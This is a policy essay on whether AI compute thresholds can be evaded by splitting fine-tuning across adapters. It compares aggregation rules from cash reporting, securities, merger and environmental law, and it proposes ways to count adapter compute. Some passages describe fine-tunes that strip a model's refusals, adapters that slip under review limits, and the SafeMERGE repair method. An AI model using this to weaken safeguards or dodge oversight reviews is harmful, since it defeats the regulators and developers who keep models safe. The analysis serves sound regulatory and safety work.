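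Some abilities seem to require joint training. Zhou and Rodolà studied adapters that let one model answer questions about another model's internal activity. They tested whether these adapters could reveal a secret word that the other model had learned to hide, which the adapters had not been trained to do. An adapter trained on two tasks together found the word 23.7% of the time. Adapters trained on only one of the tasks never exceeded 9.5%, and no merge of the two exceeded 12.6%. A developer who split the training would therefore have lost about half of this ability. This offers some reassurance about dangerous capabilities that arise only from joint training, but the evidence comes from a single kind of task.

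### Repairing an adapter with SafeMERGE

Developers can prevent or repair much of the accidental damage. One simple method is to mix examples of safe refusals into the fine-tuning data. When Qi and colleagues added 500 such examples to the Alpaca dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after fine-tuning fell from 31.8% to 19.7%. Adding 100 to a set of 100 harmful examples lowered the rate from 91.8% to 23.0%. Both models remained less safe than the original.

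Merging can also help repair a LoRA adapter's safety behaviour after training, as Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) describe in *SafeMERGE*. They first train a second adapter on at most 2,500 harmful requests paired with safe responses. This adapter works for different tasks, so developers need to train only one for each base model.

The method then finds a safety direction for each layer by comparing the model before and after its original alignment training:

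V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

V shows how alignment training changed that layer. From it, SafeMERGE calculates a matrix C that emphasises the directions in which the layer changed most:

C = V × Vᵀ / ‖V‖

Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns swapped, and ‖V‖ is the overall size of V. Multiplying the task adapter's update ΔW by C gives a version of the update that follows the safety directions more closely. The next step is to measure how similar the two versions are:

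ρ = cos(ΔW, C × ΔW)

The cosine is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. A low ρ means that the adapter has moved the layer away from the safety directions. If ρ is below a chosen cutoff, usually between 0.6 and 0.8, SafeMERGE replaces that layer's update with a weighted average of the task adapter and the safe adapter:

new update = α × ΔW_task + (1 − α) × ΔW_safe

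The other layers keep the task adapter's update unchanged. The repair itself needs no further training and can run on an ordinary processor.

Djuhera and colleagues tested SafeMERGE on four models that they had fine-tuned on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. To measure harmfulness, they gave each model a set of harmful requests and calculated the share of its answers that a separate safety model marked as unsafe.

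| Model | Harmfulness before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After SafeMERGE | Maths accuracy after fine-tuning | After SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.0% | 27.8% | 7.5% | 27.4% | 27.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.3% | 28.3% | 8.8% | 78.2% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.2% | 25.3% | 8.2% | 70.1% | 72.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.2% | 22.1% | 10.1% | 77.0% | 78.4% |

SafeMERGE made three of the four models safer than they had been before fine-tuning, with almost no loss of accuracy. It did not fully restore Llama 2's safety. Results were similar on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions. On that task, Llama 2 gave 5.8% harmful answers with another method and 8.1% with SafeMERGE, but the other method reduced its accuracy from 72.6% to 57.1%, while SafeMERGE kept it at 72.2%.

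PubMedQA is further evidence that more data does not necessarily do more damage. It has more examples than GSM8K, but fine-tuning Llama 2 on PubMedQA raised harmfulness to only 12.5%, compared with 27.8% for GSM8K's maths problems.

Djuhera and colleagues also tried selecting layers by the size of the change instead of its direction. On Llama 3.1, harmfulness fell only to 17.4%, and maths accuracy dropped to 42.1%. A large change to the weights may mean only that the model has learned its task. So a regulator who measured the size of an adapter's changes would have the same difficulty as one who measured compute.

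SafeMERGE needs the model's weights from before and after alignment, which the developers of closed models don't publish. The tests repaired single task adapters trained on harmless data, not a combination of several. They measured responses to harmful requests, so they do not show whether SafeMERGE would remove emergent misalignment, which usually leaves refusals intact. The method also helps only if the developer wants a safe model and chooses to use it.

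### What a correct total would miss

Suppose a regulator solves the splitting problem by counting the compute of every adapter in a combined model. Under the rule with a limit of 100 units, a developer has merged three harmless adapters of 30 units each, for a total of 90. The developer then adds a fourth adapter that took a millionth of a unit to train and weakens the model's refusals. The total is still almost exactly 90, which is under the limit, so no review takes place.

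Lowering the limit would not help much. On the assumptions above, the ten-example fine-tune of Llama 2 took about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. Even the European Commission's stricter draft threshold of April 2025 was about seven million times higher. A limit low enough to cover that fine-tune would also cover practically every adapter, including those meant to make models safer.

Adding up compute across runs can still catch large capability gains that a developer has split between them. But a low total doesn't show that the model still behaves safely, whether the developer used one adapter or many.

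The EU's significant-change test is more flexible in principle. The Commission could argue that a tiny fine-tune meets the test if it removes the safeguards of a model with systemic risk. But the Commission would need evidence of how the modified model behaves, because the amount of compute used would not prompt it to investigate.

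## How other fields stop people splitting below a threshold

People have long divided cash deposits, share sales, company purchases and building projects to keep each part below a legal limit, so regulators in these fields have decades of experience adding up the parts. The United States' rules on cash, and what went wrong with them, are especially well documented.

### Adding up one day's cash

Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury. A customer could avoid the report by making two deposits of $6,000, so the regulations include an aggregation rule. As of August 2026, *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* in the eCFR, an online edition of the federal regulations, requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are "by or on behalf of any person" and bring in or take out more than $10,000 in total during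 one business day. All the bank's domestic branches count as one institution, and weekend deposits count towards the next business day.

The rule applies regardless of motive. A customer who deposits $6,000 in the morning and another $6,000 in the afternoon triggers a report, even if the second deposit was an afterthought. The rule is also easy to apply, because the bank already holds the records and has to look back only a few hours. But it doesn't cover someone who deposits $6,000 on Monday and $6,000 on Tuesday, or who uses two banks.

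Deciding whether one person's transactions are "on behalf of" another can be difficult. In one ruling, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) considered a Mr Smith, who owned three businesses and paid all their employees from one account, and wrote that the answer depends on all the facts and circumstances. FinCEN later stressed in guidance that this ruling was specific to an owner who regularly used one business's money to pay another's expenses. So common ownership can matter, but so does whether the businesses operate separately.

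The bank's knowledge matters as much as the customer's identity. One money-transfer company asked FinCEN about a customer who sent cash through one of its agents and then, on the same day, took $7,000 to another agent to send to the same recipient. Neither agent knew about the other transaction, so only the company, which knew about both, could have added them together.

Ordinary businesses have a similar duty with a looser time limit. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports relating to currency in excess of $10,000* (2013), a business must report receiving more than $10,000 in cash in one transaction or in "2 or more related transactions". Payments more than 24 hours apart still count as related if the business knows, or has reason to know, that they are connected, so a car dealer must add up a customer's weekly cash instalments.

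### The crime of structuring

Banks have to file the reports, so for years it was unclear whether customers broke the law by keeping their deposits small. The U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*, an archived guide for prosecutors, says that several appeals courts did not consider this a crime, which made it harder to prosecute people who laundered drug money this way. Congress made structuring an offence in 1986. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* bars anyone from structuring a transaction, or helping someone else do so, "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirements. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases.

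The offence of structuring is much broader than the aggregation rule. The Code of Federal Regulations defines it to cover transactions in any amount, made alone or with others, at one or more institutions and on one or more days, even if the total does not exceed $10,000 at any single institution on any single day. The definition relies on the person's purpose instead of the limits on time and place that make the aggregation rule easy to apply.

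The first major dispute was over what the defendant had to know. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Reno, Nevada, casino in October 1988 and returned a week later with $100,000 in cash. An official told him that the casino would have to report a cash payment above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's check, and provided a limousine and an employee to take him to nearby banks. The banks had the same duty to report, so Ratzlaf bought checks for less than $10,000, each from a different bank. According to the dissenting opinion, each check was for $9,500 and he paid off $76,000 with them, which would make eight checks. At some banks, he and his wife tried to buy one each, but cancelled when they learned that the bank would have to file a report. The aggregation rule worked within a single bank but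 did not stop them from splitting the purchases across banks.

Ratzlaf admitted that he had split the purchases to avoid the reports, but said he did not know this was illegal. The law at the time punished only people who violated it "willfully", and five of the nine justices accepted his defence. They reasoned that the offence already required that a person intended to evade the reports, so "willfully" had to mean that the person also knew structuring was illegal.

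The majority also doubted that splitting is obviously wrong. They gave the example of a shopkeeper who takes $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once, because she thinks reports to the government might lead to a tax audit. They also cited an 1873 case about a two-cent tax on checks of $20 or more, in which the Court had said a person could legally pay a $20 debt with two $10 checks.

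Justice Blackmun, writing for the four dissenters, replied that anyone guilty of structuring must already know that the law regulates large cash transactions, and could hardly be surprised that it also forbids evasion. Ten of the eleven federal appeals courts that had considered the question had taken the same view.

After the decision, prosecutors had to drop many pending cases because investigators had generally not collected evidence of what defendants knew about the structuring law, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. People already convicted began asking courts to overturn their convictions. Congress removed the willfulness requirement in September 1994. Prosecutors now have to prove that a defendant knew of the bank's duty to report and acted to evade it, but not that the defendant knew structuring was a crime, so the shopkeeper in the majority's example would be guilty.

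Banks are responsible for much of the detection of structuring, because they must also report suspicious activity below $10,000. The Cato Institute's May 2026 testimony, *Modernizing the BSA for Financial Crime in the 21st Century*, lists transactions below the cash-report threshold among the most common reasons for these reports. A customer who makes many deposits just under the threshold to avoid a cash report may therefore attract attention.

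### Small businesses with lawful cash

A pattern of small deposits doesn't show why someone made them. Carole Hinders ran a cash-only Mexican restaurant in Iowa and often deposited small sums. According to Judge Colloton, writing in a later appeal, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) seized $32,820.56 from her business account in May 2013 on the allegation that she had structured her deposits. The Institute for Justice's *Beyond Taxes* describes a similar case in which the IRS took more than $446,000 from the Hirsch brothers, who supplied snacks to convenience stores on Long Island. The IRS did not charge Hinders or the brothers with a crime, and both businesses eventually recovered their money. The Institute for Justice represented them, so it isn't a neutral source, but a government audit supports its broader criticism.

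The IRS relied on civil forfeiture, which lets the government take property involved in a violation without convicting the owner. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) examined these seizures in *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017). In 231 cases involving lawfully earned money, owners forfeited $17.1 million, an average of about $74,000 per case. The Institute for Justice notes that 91% of the cases in the audit's sample involved lawful money.

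Investigators had justified the seizures mainly by patterns of deposits, and usually interviewed the owners only afterwards. Owners gave realistic explanations or defences in 54 investigations, and in 43 of those TIGTA found no evidence that investigators had considered these explanations or defences. This was partly a failure of procedure, but a rule based on purpose also makes such mistakes more likely when officials can see the transactions much more easily than the reasons for them.

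The IRS announced in October 2014 that it would stop seizing lawfully earned money for structuring alone, except in exceptional circumstances. The Justice Department restricted its use of forfeiture the following March. The number of investigations in which the IRS used civil forfeiture mainly for structuring fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 in 2015, though it was already falling before the change.

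Congress made the limits on the IRS permanent in 2019. The IRS may seize property for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or the owner structured it to conceal another crime (statute reproduced by FindLaw). If the owner requests a hearing in time, the IRS must return the property unless a court finds probable cause, normally within 30 days (PolicyRisk's version of the statute).

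Many owners also recovered money that the government had already taken. Cronan (2018) told Congress in *Testimony of John P. Cronan* that the Justice Department had spent 18 months reviewing 256 petitions in IRS structuring cases. According to the Institute for Justice, the IRS voluntarily returned more than $9.9 million to 174 owners. The 2019 law restricts what the IRS may seize, but structuring lawful cash is still a crime.

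### A threshold from 1972

The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) calculated that the equivalent in 2023 was about $72,880, and that an inflation-adjusted threshold would have reduced reports by at least 90% a year since 2014. Instead, the annual number rose by about 62% between 2002 and 2023. A letter from members of Congress, which Orrick (2026) summarises, cites GAO's finding that law enforcement agencies accessed only 5.4% of the reports. An unread report may still deter someone, but banks have to pay to file it.

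Two bills introduced in 2025 would raise the general threshold, which was still $10,000 in August 2026, to $30,000. The Senate version, the U.S. Congress' *STREAMLINE Act* (2025), would give the Treasury 180 days to make the change, according to BillTrack50's *STREAMLINE Act* (2025). The Treasury could also act on its own. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the department was considering higher thresholds that might take account of how long a bank has known a customer.

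Near the Mexican border, the threshold for some businesses has instead fallen sharply. The Cato Institute (2026), which opposes the change, says the government lowered it to $200 in 2025, then raised it to $1,000 after public criticism and a lawsuit. PolicyRisk's *Border Cash Transactions Now Under Stricter Federal Watch* describes an order that, from March to September 2026, applied the $1,000 threshold to money services businesses, such as money transmitters and check cashers, in listed counties and postal areas. Blankenship (2026), in *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions*, reported in September that the requirement covered certain businesses in Texas and New Mexico.

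A lower threshold makes splitting more work. Someone with $9,000 would need ten payments to keep each below $1,000, and about 45 to keep each at $200 or less. But a lower threshold also subjects many more ordinary customers to reporting. The Cato Institute cites a business owner who said the change had destroyed her business.

### Share sales under Rule 152

In the United States, a company that sells shares or other securities must register the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) unless an exemption applies. Some exemptions limit how much a company can raise. One allows up to $10 million in 12 months, and another allows up to $5 million through crowdfunding. Other exemptions limit who may buy or how the company may advertise. A company could try to avoid registration by dividing one large sale into several exempt ones, so regulators sometimes "integrate" the sales, or treat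 them as one.

For decades, the SEC used five factors from a 1962 release to decide whether separate sales counted as one offering. It considered whether the sales were part of a single plan of financing, involved the same class of security, took place at about the same time, brought in the same kind of payment and served the same general purpose. In *SEC v. Murphy* (1980), a federal appeals court applied them to a promoter who had sold interests in about 30 partnerships that bought cable television systems. The partnerships were legally separate, but the court treated the sales as one offering, which reached some 400 investors and did not qualify for the exemption.

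The five-factor test caught schemes like this but was hard to apply in advance. The SEC had not specified how many factors had to be present or how much each one mattered, so a company could not be sure whether a second sale would invalidate the exemption for the first. Rule 152 replaced the test in 2021. A company must now show that each sale complies with the registration rules or qualifies for its own exemption. Sales more than 30 days apart generally count separately, so a company that needs money in stages can schedule them accordingly. This protection does not apply if the sales are part of a plan to evade registration, even if the company has technically followed the rule. If an exemption has a 12-month limit, everything sold under it during that period still counts toward the limit.

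### Merger notification and 16 CFR 801.90

Companies must notify the United States government before a large merger so that officials can investigate it first. In 2026, the basic threshold was $133.9 million. Some related purchases automatically count together. For example, a buyer that acquires assets from the same seller twice within 180 days generally has to count both. Under 16 CFR 801.90, officials also disregard any transaction or device whose purpose is to avoid notification, and apply the law to the substance of the deal.

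Canon's purchase of Toshiba's medical equipment business in 2016 shows why a purely arithmetical rule would not be enough. Toshiba needed the money before its financial year ended, which was too soon for the normal review. The companies therefore split the ownership rights: a new company bought the voting shares for about $900, while Canon paid $6.1 billion for a non-voting share and options to acquire the voting shares later. On paper, Canon had bought no votes and so had no purchase to report to regulators. The US government alleged that the deal was structured to avoid the reporting requirement, and in 2019 Canon and Toshiba each agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle the case. A penalty that small relative to the price may not deter a company in a similar hurry.

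The rules work less well when a buyer acquires many small companies from different sellers. Each purchase may be made without any intent to avoid the rules, which generally don't add together purchases from unrelated sellers. In a 2021 study, the Federal Trade Commission counted 616 acquisitions worth at least $1 million that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft had made between 2010 and 2019 without having to notify the agency. Some of these were above the size threshold but qualified for other exemptions.

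### Irish bogs and forests

EU law requires an environmental assessment for projects likely to have significant effects. For many kinds of project, governments may set thresholds to decide which ones need it. Ireland set its thresholds at 50 hectares for peat extraction and 70 hectares for planting forests. In case C-392/96, *Commission v Ireland* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice held that Ireland had exceeded its discretion by considering only the size of projects and ignoring their location and combined effects.

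The Court held that projects could not be split to circumvent the directive, and that several projects must not all escape assessment if their combined effects are likely to be significant. It noted that different developers could plant forests near one another without assessment, as long as each stayed below 70 hectares over three years. This reasoning does not depend on a common owner, a shared plan or an intention to evade, because the damage to a bog or a valley is the same whether one company or five cause it.

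The Irish thresholds had also failed in practice. No peat extraction project had undergone an assessment, although mechanised extraction was steadily destroying bogs of conservation value. The Court required Ireland to take combined effects into account but did not set the period or distance within which projects should be added together. National authorities must therefore decide which neighbouring projects matter, and a developer may need an assessment because of work by others that it cannot control.

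### Linked changes at a factory

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) faces a similar problem when factories expand in stages. An existing large plant needs a demanding permit for a change that increases pollution significantly, defined for nitrogen oxides as at least 40 tons a year. A plant could avoid this requirement by treating two changes that each add 25 tons a year as separate projects.

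In 1993, the EPA considered how to treat a series of small permits at a 3M research centre in Maplewood, Minnesota. Its determination listed signs that permits might belong to one project, including applications made within a short time, shared funding and company statements about future production. The determination was not a court judgment, but other officials later used it as guidance. The signs were open to interpretation, and the EPA's case-by-case decisions left companies uncertain.

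In January 2009, the EPA issued a clearer test, under which changes count together if they are "substantially related". This usually means that they depend on each other technically or economically. Happening at about the same time is not enough. The EPA presumes that changes three or more years apart are separate, although evidence can rebut this. The agency suspended the test almost immediately, and companies and officials had no settled answer until it took effect in 2018.

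### The parts of an aggregation rule

These rules are built from five parts.

| Rule | Whose acts count together | Over what period | What links them | Does intent matter? | Who does the adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash aggregation | One person's, including acts on their behalf | One business day | The person and the direction of the cash | No | The bank |
| Structuring offence | One person's or a group's | Any period | A purpose of evading reports | Yes | Investigators, often after a bank's report |
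| Securities, Rule 152 | One issuer's | Usually sales within 30 days of each other | Whether each sale qualifies separately | Only for plans to evade | The issuer |
| US merger notification | One buyer's, usually from one seller | 180 days for assets | The parties and the substance of the deal | Only under the avoidance rule | The companies |
| EU environmental assessment | Any developers' | No fixed period | Combined environmental effects | No | National authorities |
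| EPA project test | One plant's | Presumed separate after three years | Technical or economic dependence | No | The plant, subject to official review |

A short, fixed period makes a rule predictable, but people then know how long to wait. For this reason, the securities and cash rules each combine a simple calculation with a broader ban on evasion. Officials can settle most cases with little work by using the calculation, and they have to prove a purpose only when someone has worked around it. With only the ban, they would have to investigate motives in every case. Ratzlaf could have gone from bank to bank without breaking any law if the calculation had been the only rule.

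Linking acts by how they relate to each other, as the EPA does, is harder to exploit than a fixed time period but gives officials more discretion. It may suit projects that take years, because two changes can clearly depend on each other even when they are made years apart.

Whether a rule can cover unconnected people depends on whose acts it counts. Most of these rules start from one customer, issuer, buyer or plant, and include others only if they act together or for one another. The EU rule starts from the affected environment, so it can count the work of unconnected people, but someone must then decide which of them bears the burden of the assessment.

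Whoever has to add up the parts also needs records of them all, so the duty is of little use if it falls on someone who can see only one part. Banks know about their own customers' deposits and companies know what they have bought, but a forestry company may know little about its neighbours' plans.

### Where the comparison with adapters is weak

Cash reporting depends on an intermediary, the bank, which sees the deposits, must keep records and can lose its business if it ignores the rules. But someone who has downloaded a base model and several adapters can merge them on a private computer, where nobody else has a duty to report. Even a cloud company that checks customers who rent large amounts of computing power might never see a merge, because merging takes so little compute.

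Money also adds up exactly, so two deposits of $6,000 always total $12,000, but the effects of two adapters may not add up in the same way as their compute. The EU's environmental rule avoids this problem because it is based on effects, although officials can inspect a physical site such as a bog more easily than a privately held model.

Copying complicates the count further. A customer cannot deposit the same notes at two banks, but thousands of people can use the same adapter at once. Its training compute might count towards thousands of combined models, most of them harmless. The adapter also remains available indefinitely, so a counting period that starts when its developer trains it could end years before someone combines it with others.

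Companies that sell shares or merge usually need contracts that a court will enforce, and new forests are visible from the road, so there is evidence even when nobody files a report. A person who combines strangers' adapters needs no contract with them and may leave no record except the combined model.

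## Rules that add adapters together

A rule that adds adapters together has to specify whose training counts and what links one adapter to another. Few proposals are this detailed, but two publications, one mainly about US rules and the other about EU rules, describe ways to add up changes to a model.

### Counting fine-tuning above 15%

Executive Order 14110 did not specify whether fine-tuning counted towards its threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos pointed out that a developer could train a model to just below the threshold, continue training it on general data and call that fine-tuning. They recommended counting fine-tuning compute only once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, "in one instance or in the aggregate".

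They considered counting all fine-tuning but thought regulators could not keep track of it. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of pre-training, and Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, already listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama. The 15% threshold is meant to separate this ordinary fine-tuning from retraining that is only called fine-tuning.

Suppose a developer trains a base model with 8.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and adds five adapters of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP each. Each adapter uses 3.4% of the original compute, so none would count alone. Together they use 17%, so all of their compute counts and the combined model reaches 1.03 × 10²⁶ FLOP, above the threshold. With only four adapters, the fine-tuning would use 13.6% and the official total would stay at 8.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

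Pistillo and Villalobos do not specify the period over which to count "in the aggregate", or whether the count includes adapters from different people. They also write of compute added in "multiple installments", which fits one developer training one model in stages much better than a collection of adapters made by strangers.

### How strong the 14.4% finding is

Pistillo and Villalobos wanted the smallest increase in compute that produces a detectable improvement. They took their data from the Chinchilla paper, a 2022 study of how language models improve with more training. It measures a model's loss, which is its error in predicting unseen text. The loss varies by about 1% by chance, so they required a fall of about 2% to be 95% confident of a real improvement. They assumed that loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15, which gives

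0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

A 2% improvement therefore needs 14.4% more compute, which they rounded up to 15% to avoid false positives.

This is weak evidence about fine-tuning, because the Chinchilla models were trained from scratch on general text. Fine-tuning uses data chosen for a purpose and can achieve more with less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos report test scores for three families of models fine-tuned with less than 10% of their original compute, and note that the effect on narrow tasks can be significant. They also cite a method that greatly improved performance with 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training compute.

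The figure is also sensitive to its assumptions. If chance variation were half as large, a 1% fall in loss would be enough, and the same formula would give 7% more compute. The formula also allows compute to reduce the loss to zero, whereas the Chinchilla paper's equation includes a floor that training can't get below. If half of the loss were above the floor, a 2% fall in the total would be a 4% fall in that half, which would take 31% more compute.

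The better argument for 15% is cost. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 10²⁶ FLOP costs around $100 million, so 15% would cost about $15 million, which is too much for individuals and most research groups. They counted fewer than ten developers with models trained with more than 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, few enough for a regulator to monitor. But five separate contributors could split the cost at $3 million each.

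The government revoked the executive order before anyone adopted the proposal. California then chose the broader option that Pistillo and Villalobos had rejected. SB 53 counts any later fine-tuning by the developer, however small.

### Counting the base model once

Erben and colleagues, in their study for the Joint Research Centre, count all computation that directly contributes to updating the final model's weights, unless there is a clear reason to leave it out. For doubtful techniques, they count the computation if it updates the final weights directly or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Their examples of direct updates include training with part of the model frozen, which is how developers train adapters.

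When someone merges models that share a base, Erben and colleagues would count the base once and add the compute that went into each specialised version:

C_total = C_base + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ

For the base model of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP with five adapters of 6 × 10²³ each, the total is 9.0 × 10²⁴. If a regulator instead treated each adapter and its base as a complete model and added up all five, the total would be 3.3 × 10²⁵, more than three times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. This total is higher because it counts the same pre-training run five times.

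Erben and colleagues would not add together the compute of models in an ensemble, because no weights change. The complete models stay separate, and software chooses among them or among their answers. They would also not add compute when a developer builds existing models into a "mixture of experts", a single model in which only some parts process each token. They would count only the largest component. Five tuned versions of the same base would count as 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP if merged, but as 6.6 × 10²⁴ if the developer made each one an expert. Erben and colleagues would reconsider if developers began to use this difference to hide compute.

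Their list does not include stacked adapters. The files in a stack remain separate, as in an ensemble, but the stack computes the same thing as a merged model, so it makes more sense to add the adapters' compute together.

### The 20% allowance

Erben and colleagues would let a provider skip detailed tracking of any operations that together use less than 20% of total training compute, as long as it certifies that they stay below that share. The regulator could still require the provider to count a particular technique that raised concerns.

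The 20% is based on the error in measuring compute, not on how much fine-tuning is harmless. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of compute estimates, one based on the hardware and one on the number of parameters, and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The geometric mean of two estimates that far apart differs from each by a factor of √1.4, or about 1.18, and they rounded this 18% difference up to 20%.

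An allowance of this size could matter near a threshold. Suppose a provider's main training run takes 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and its five adapters take 4.2 × 10²³ each. The total is 1.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the adapters account for 2.1 × 10²⁴ of it, or just under 20%. If the provider leaves them out, it reports 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and stays below the 10²⁵ threshold.

One adapter of 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP would also fit into the allowance, so splitting gains nothing if the provider gets only one allowance for all its small items. Splitting helps if the allowance renews with each release. A provider that adds just under 20% of the new total each time multiplies the model's compute by about 1.25, so after five releases the model has had about three times its original training compute, with none of the additions tracked. Several companies modifying the same model in turn could get the same result if each had its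 own allowance. To prevent this, the 20% limit would have to apply to all small items added over the model's life, whoever adds them. Somebody would then have to record every small item to know when the total reaches 20%, although the allowance was meant to make those records unnecessary.

### How Thomson Reuters added up its stages

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters, the information company, further trained Alibaba's open model Qwen3.5-397B in stages for legal, tax and news work. The company updated all the weights instead of using adapters, but the compute is counted the same way. The stages ranged from 2.1 × 10²¹ to 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP and totaled 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP under the hardware method in the EU guidelines. This total includes compute from the chips that ran other models to score the answers. The final training run cost less than $450,000, and the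 average score across the company's tests rose from 73.0% to 78.5%.

Chen and colleagues compare the 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP with the 10²⁵ threshold and conclude that the model is not in the systemic-risk tier. They leave out Alibaba's original training of the model, which the EU guidelines would include in a cumulative total, but their conclusion is probably still right. Qwen3.5-397B uses about 17 billion parameters for each token. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, as it did Qwen3, the original run took about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the total is about 4.1 × 10²⁴.

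On that assumption, the largest stage used about 7% of the original compute and the whole modification about 12.5%, below both the 15% line and the EU's one third. Two modifications of that size would total 25%, and three would total 38%. The first took three months to develop, and Chen and colleagues expect later ones to go substantially faster. If a regulator added the modifications together, a company working at this pace could pass the EU's threshold within a year.

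A percentage allowance can miss a small amount of training that changes a model's behavior. Chen and colleagues separately list an earlier stage that was meant to change the model's values and took only 5.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about a thousandth of the later training. The model's score for political neutrality rose from 51.5% to 85.3%, while its score on adversarial safety tests fell from 95.9% to 78.8%.

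### Five rules

Suppose again that a regulator reviews any modification that uses more than 100 units of training compute. The regulator could count compute towards that threshold in at least five ways.

| Rule | What it adds together |
|---|---|
| Single-adapter rule | Nothing: each adapter counts alone |
| Merge rule | All adapters that someone writes into one set of weights |
| Actor rule | Everything one person or company trains for the same base model within 12 months |
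| Ancestry rule | Every training run behind the current model since the base model's release, whoever did it |
| Plan rule | Everything that people train in order to use it together, whoever does it and whenever |

The merge rule and the ancestry rule build on the method that Erben and colleagues propose. The actor rule resembles the way banks total a customer's cash transactions each day, and the plan rule resembles the anti-avoidance rules in securities and merger law.

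Six cases show how the rules differ:

- A publisher trains forty adapters of 5 units each in a year, on unrelated subjects, and nobody combines them.
- A hobbyist downloads and merges five strangers' adapters of 30 units each.
- A company divides a 150-unit project into five equal parts, trains them within a year and merges them.
- The same company has five subsidiaries train one part each, and then merges the parts itself.
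- The company trains all five parts but stacks them and never merges them.
- A company trains a 10-unit update every month and merges it into the previous version.

| Case | Single-adapter rule | Merge rule | Actor rule | Ancestry rule | Plan rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forty unrelated adapters | No review | No review | Review at the 21st | No review | No review |
| Hobbyist merging strangers' work | No review | Review | No review | Review | Probably no review |
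| Five parts of one plan | No review | Review | Review at the fourth part | Review | Review |
| The same, through affiliates | No review | Review | Only if affiliates count as one | Review | Review |
| Stacked, never merged | No review | No review | Review at the fourth part | Only if a stack counts as a model | Review |
| Monthly updates | No review | Only if earlier merges carry over | Review in month 11 | Review in month 11 | Probably review |

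The single-adapter rule is the easiest to follow, since each developer needs only its own records, but it leads to no review in any of the six cases. The merge rule does better and places the duty on whoever made the combined model, but the company can avoid it by keeping its five files separate.

The actor rule gives the strangest results. The publisher of forty harmless adapters faces a review, while the hobbyist, who has trained nothing, does not. A company can also avoid review by training slowly. At 8 units a month, it never exceeds 96 in any 12 months, but it adds 480 over five years. Affiliates are easier to deal with because a law can treat companies under common control as one, as California does for revenue. To cover contractors, a legislator could borrow the European Commission's wording, which includes development "on behalf of the provider".

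### Following a model's ancestry

The ancestry rule treats two models with the same training history alike, regardless of how many companies made them. Applying it requires a list of the training runs behind each model, not just their total. Suppose one merged model contains adapters of 40 and 20 units, and another contains the same 40-unit adapter and one of 25. Someone who merges the two models and adds their totals of 60 and 65 gets 125 units and faces a review, but this counts the shared adapter twice, and the distinct runs add up to only 85. Counting each run once extends the treatment that Erben and colleagues give to a shared base.

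An ancestry count also never goes down, so any model that people keep improving will eventually pass the limit, perhaps because of a trivial update. The regulator could restart the count after each review and treat the reviewed version as the new base. In the monthly case, the company would then have a review about every eleven months.

Another difficulty is that a unit of compute achieves more today than it did in the past. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, 30 units of training today achieve as much as 270 units did two years ago. The estimate is for training whole models and may not hold for adapters, but it suggests that a count going far back through an adapter's ancestry gives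 old runs too much weight.

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have made some of this arithmetic unnecessary. As Pistillo and Villalobos describe it, the bill's category of "covered model derivative" included unmodified copies of a covered model, copies with fine-tuning below a separate threshold, and copies combined with other software. A derivative would have stayed linked to the covered model however small the change, so splitting a change into parts would not have removed the link. But this works only if the base model is already above the threshold for covered models.

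### Proving a common plan

The plan rule gives the most sensible results in the table, but the regulator has to prove that the plan existed. Good evidence would be a budget or schedule that covers all the adapters, or adapters with the same settings trained on complementary parts of one dataset. The rule also covers a company that publishes five adapters from one plan and leaves its customers to load them together, while the ancestry rule might attribute the combination to the customers.

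It works less well for combinations that nobody planned. The hospital group trained five adapters for separate reasons and had no common plan until an engineer loaded them all in December. The ancestry rule would cover that combination if it treated a stack of adapters as one model.

The two rules therefore complement each other. An ancestry count that restarts after each review and includes stacks would settle most cases, and the plan rule would apply when someone had arranged the work to avoid the count, as similar rules do in securities and cash regulation. The hobbyist who combines five strangers' adapters remains the most doubtful case, because a review may be out of proportion to what those adapters add to the model.

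### Merging can add compute faster than capability

Erben and colleagues recommend adding up the compute of merged models, even though they think the sum exaggerates the gain. They also worry that thresholds could discourage merging, a research technique that some large developers routinely use to combine parallel training runs.

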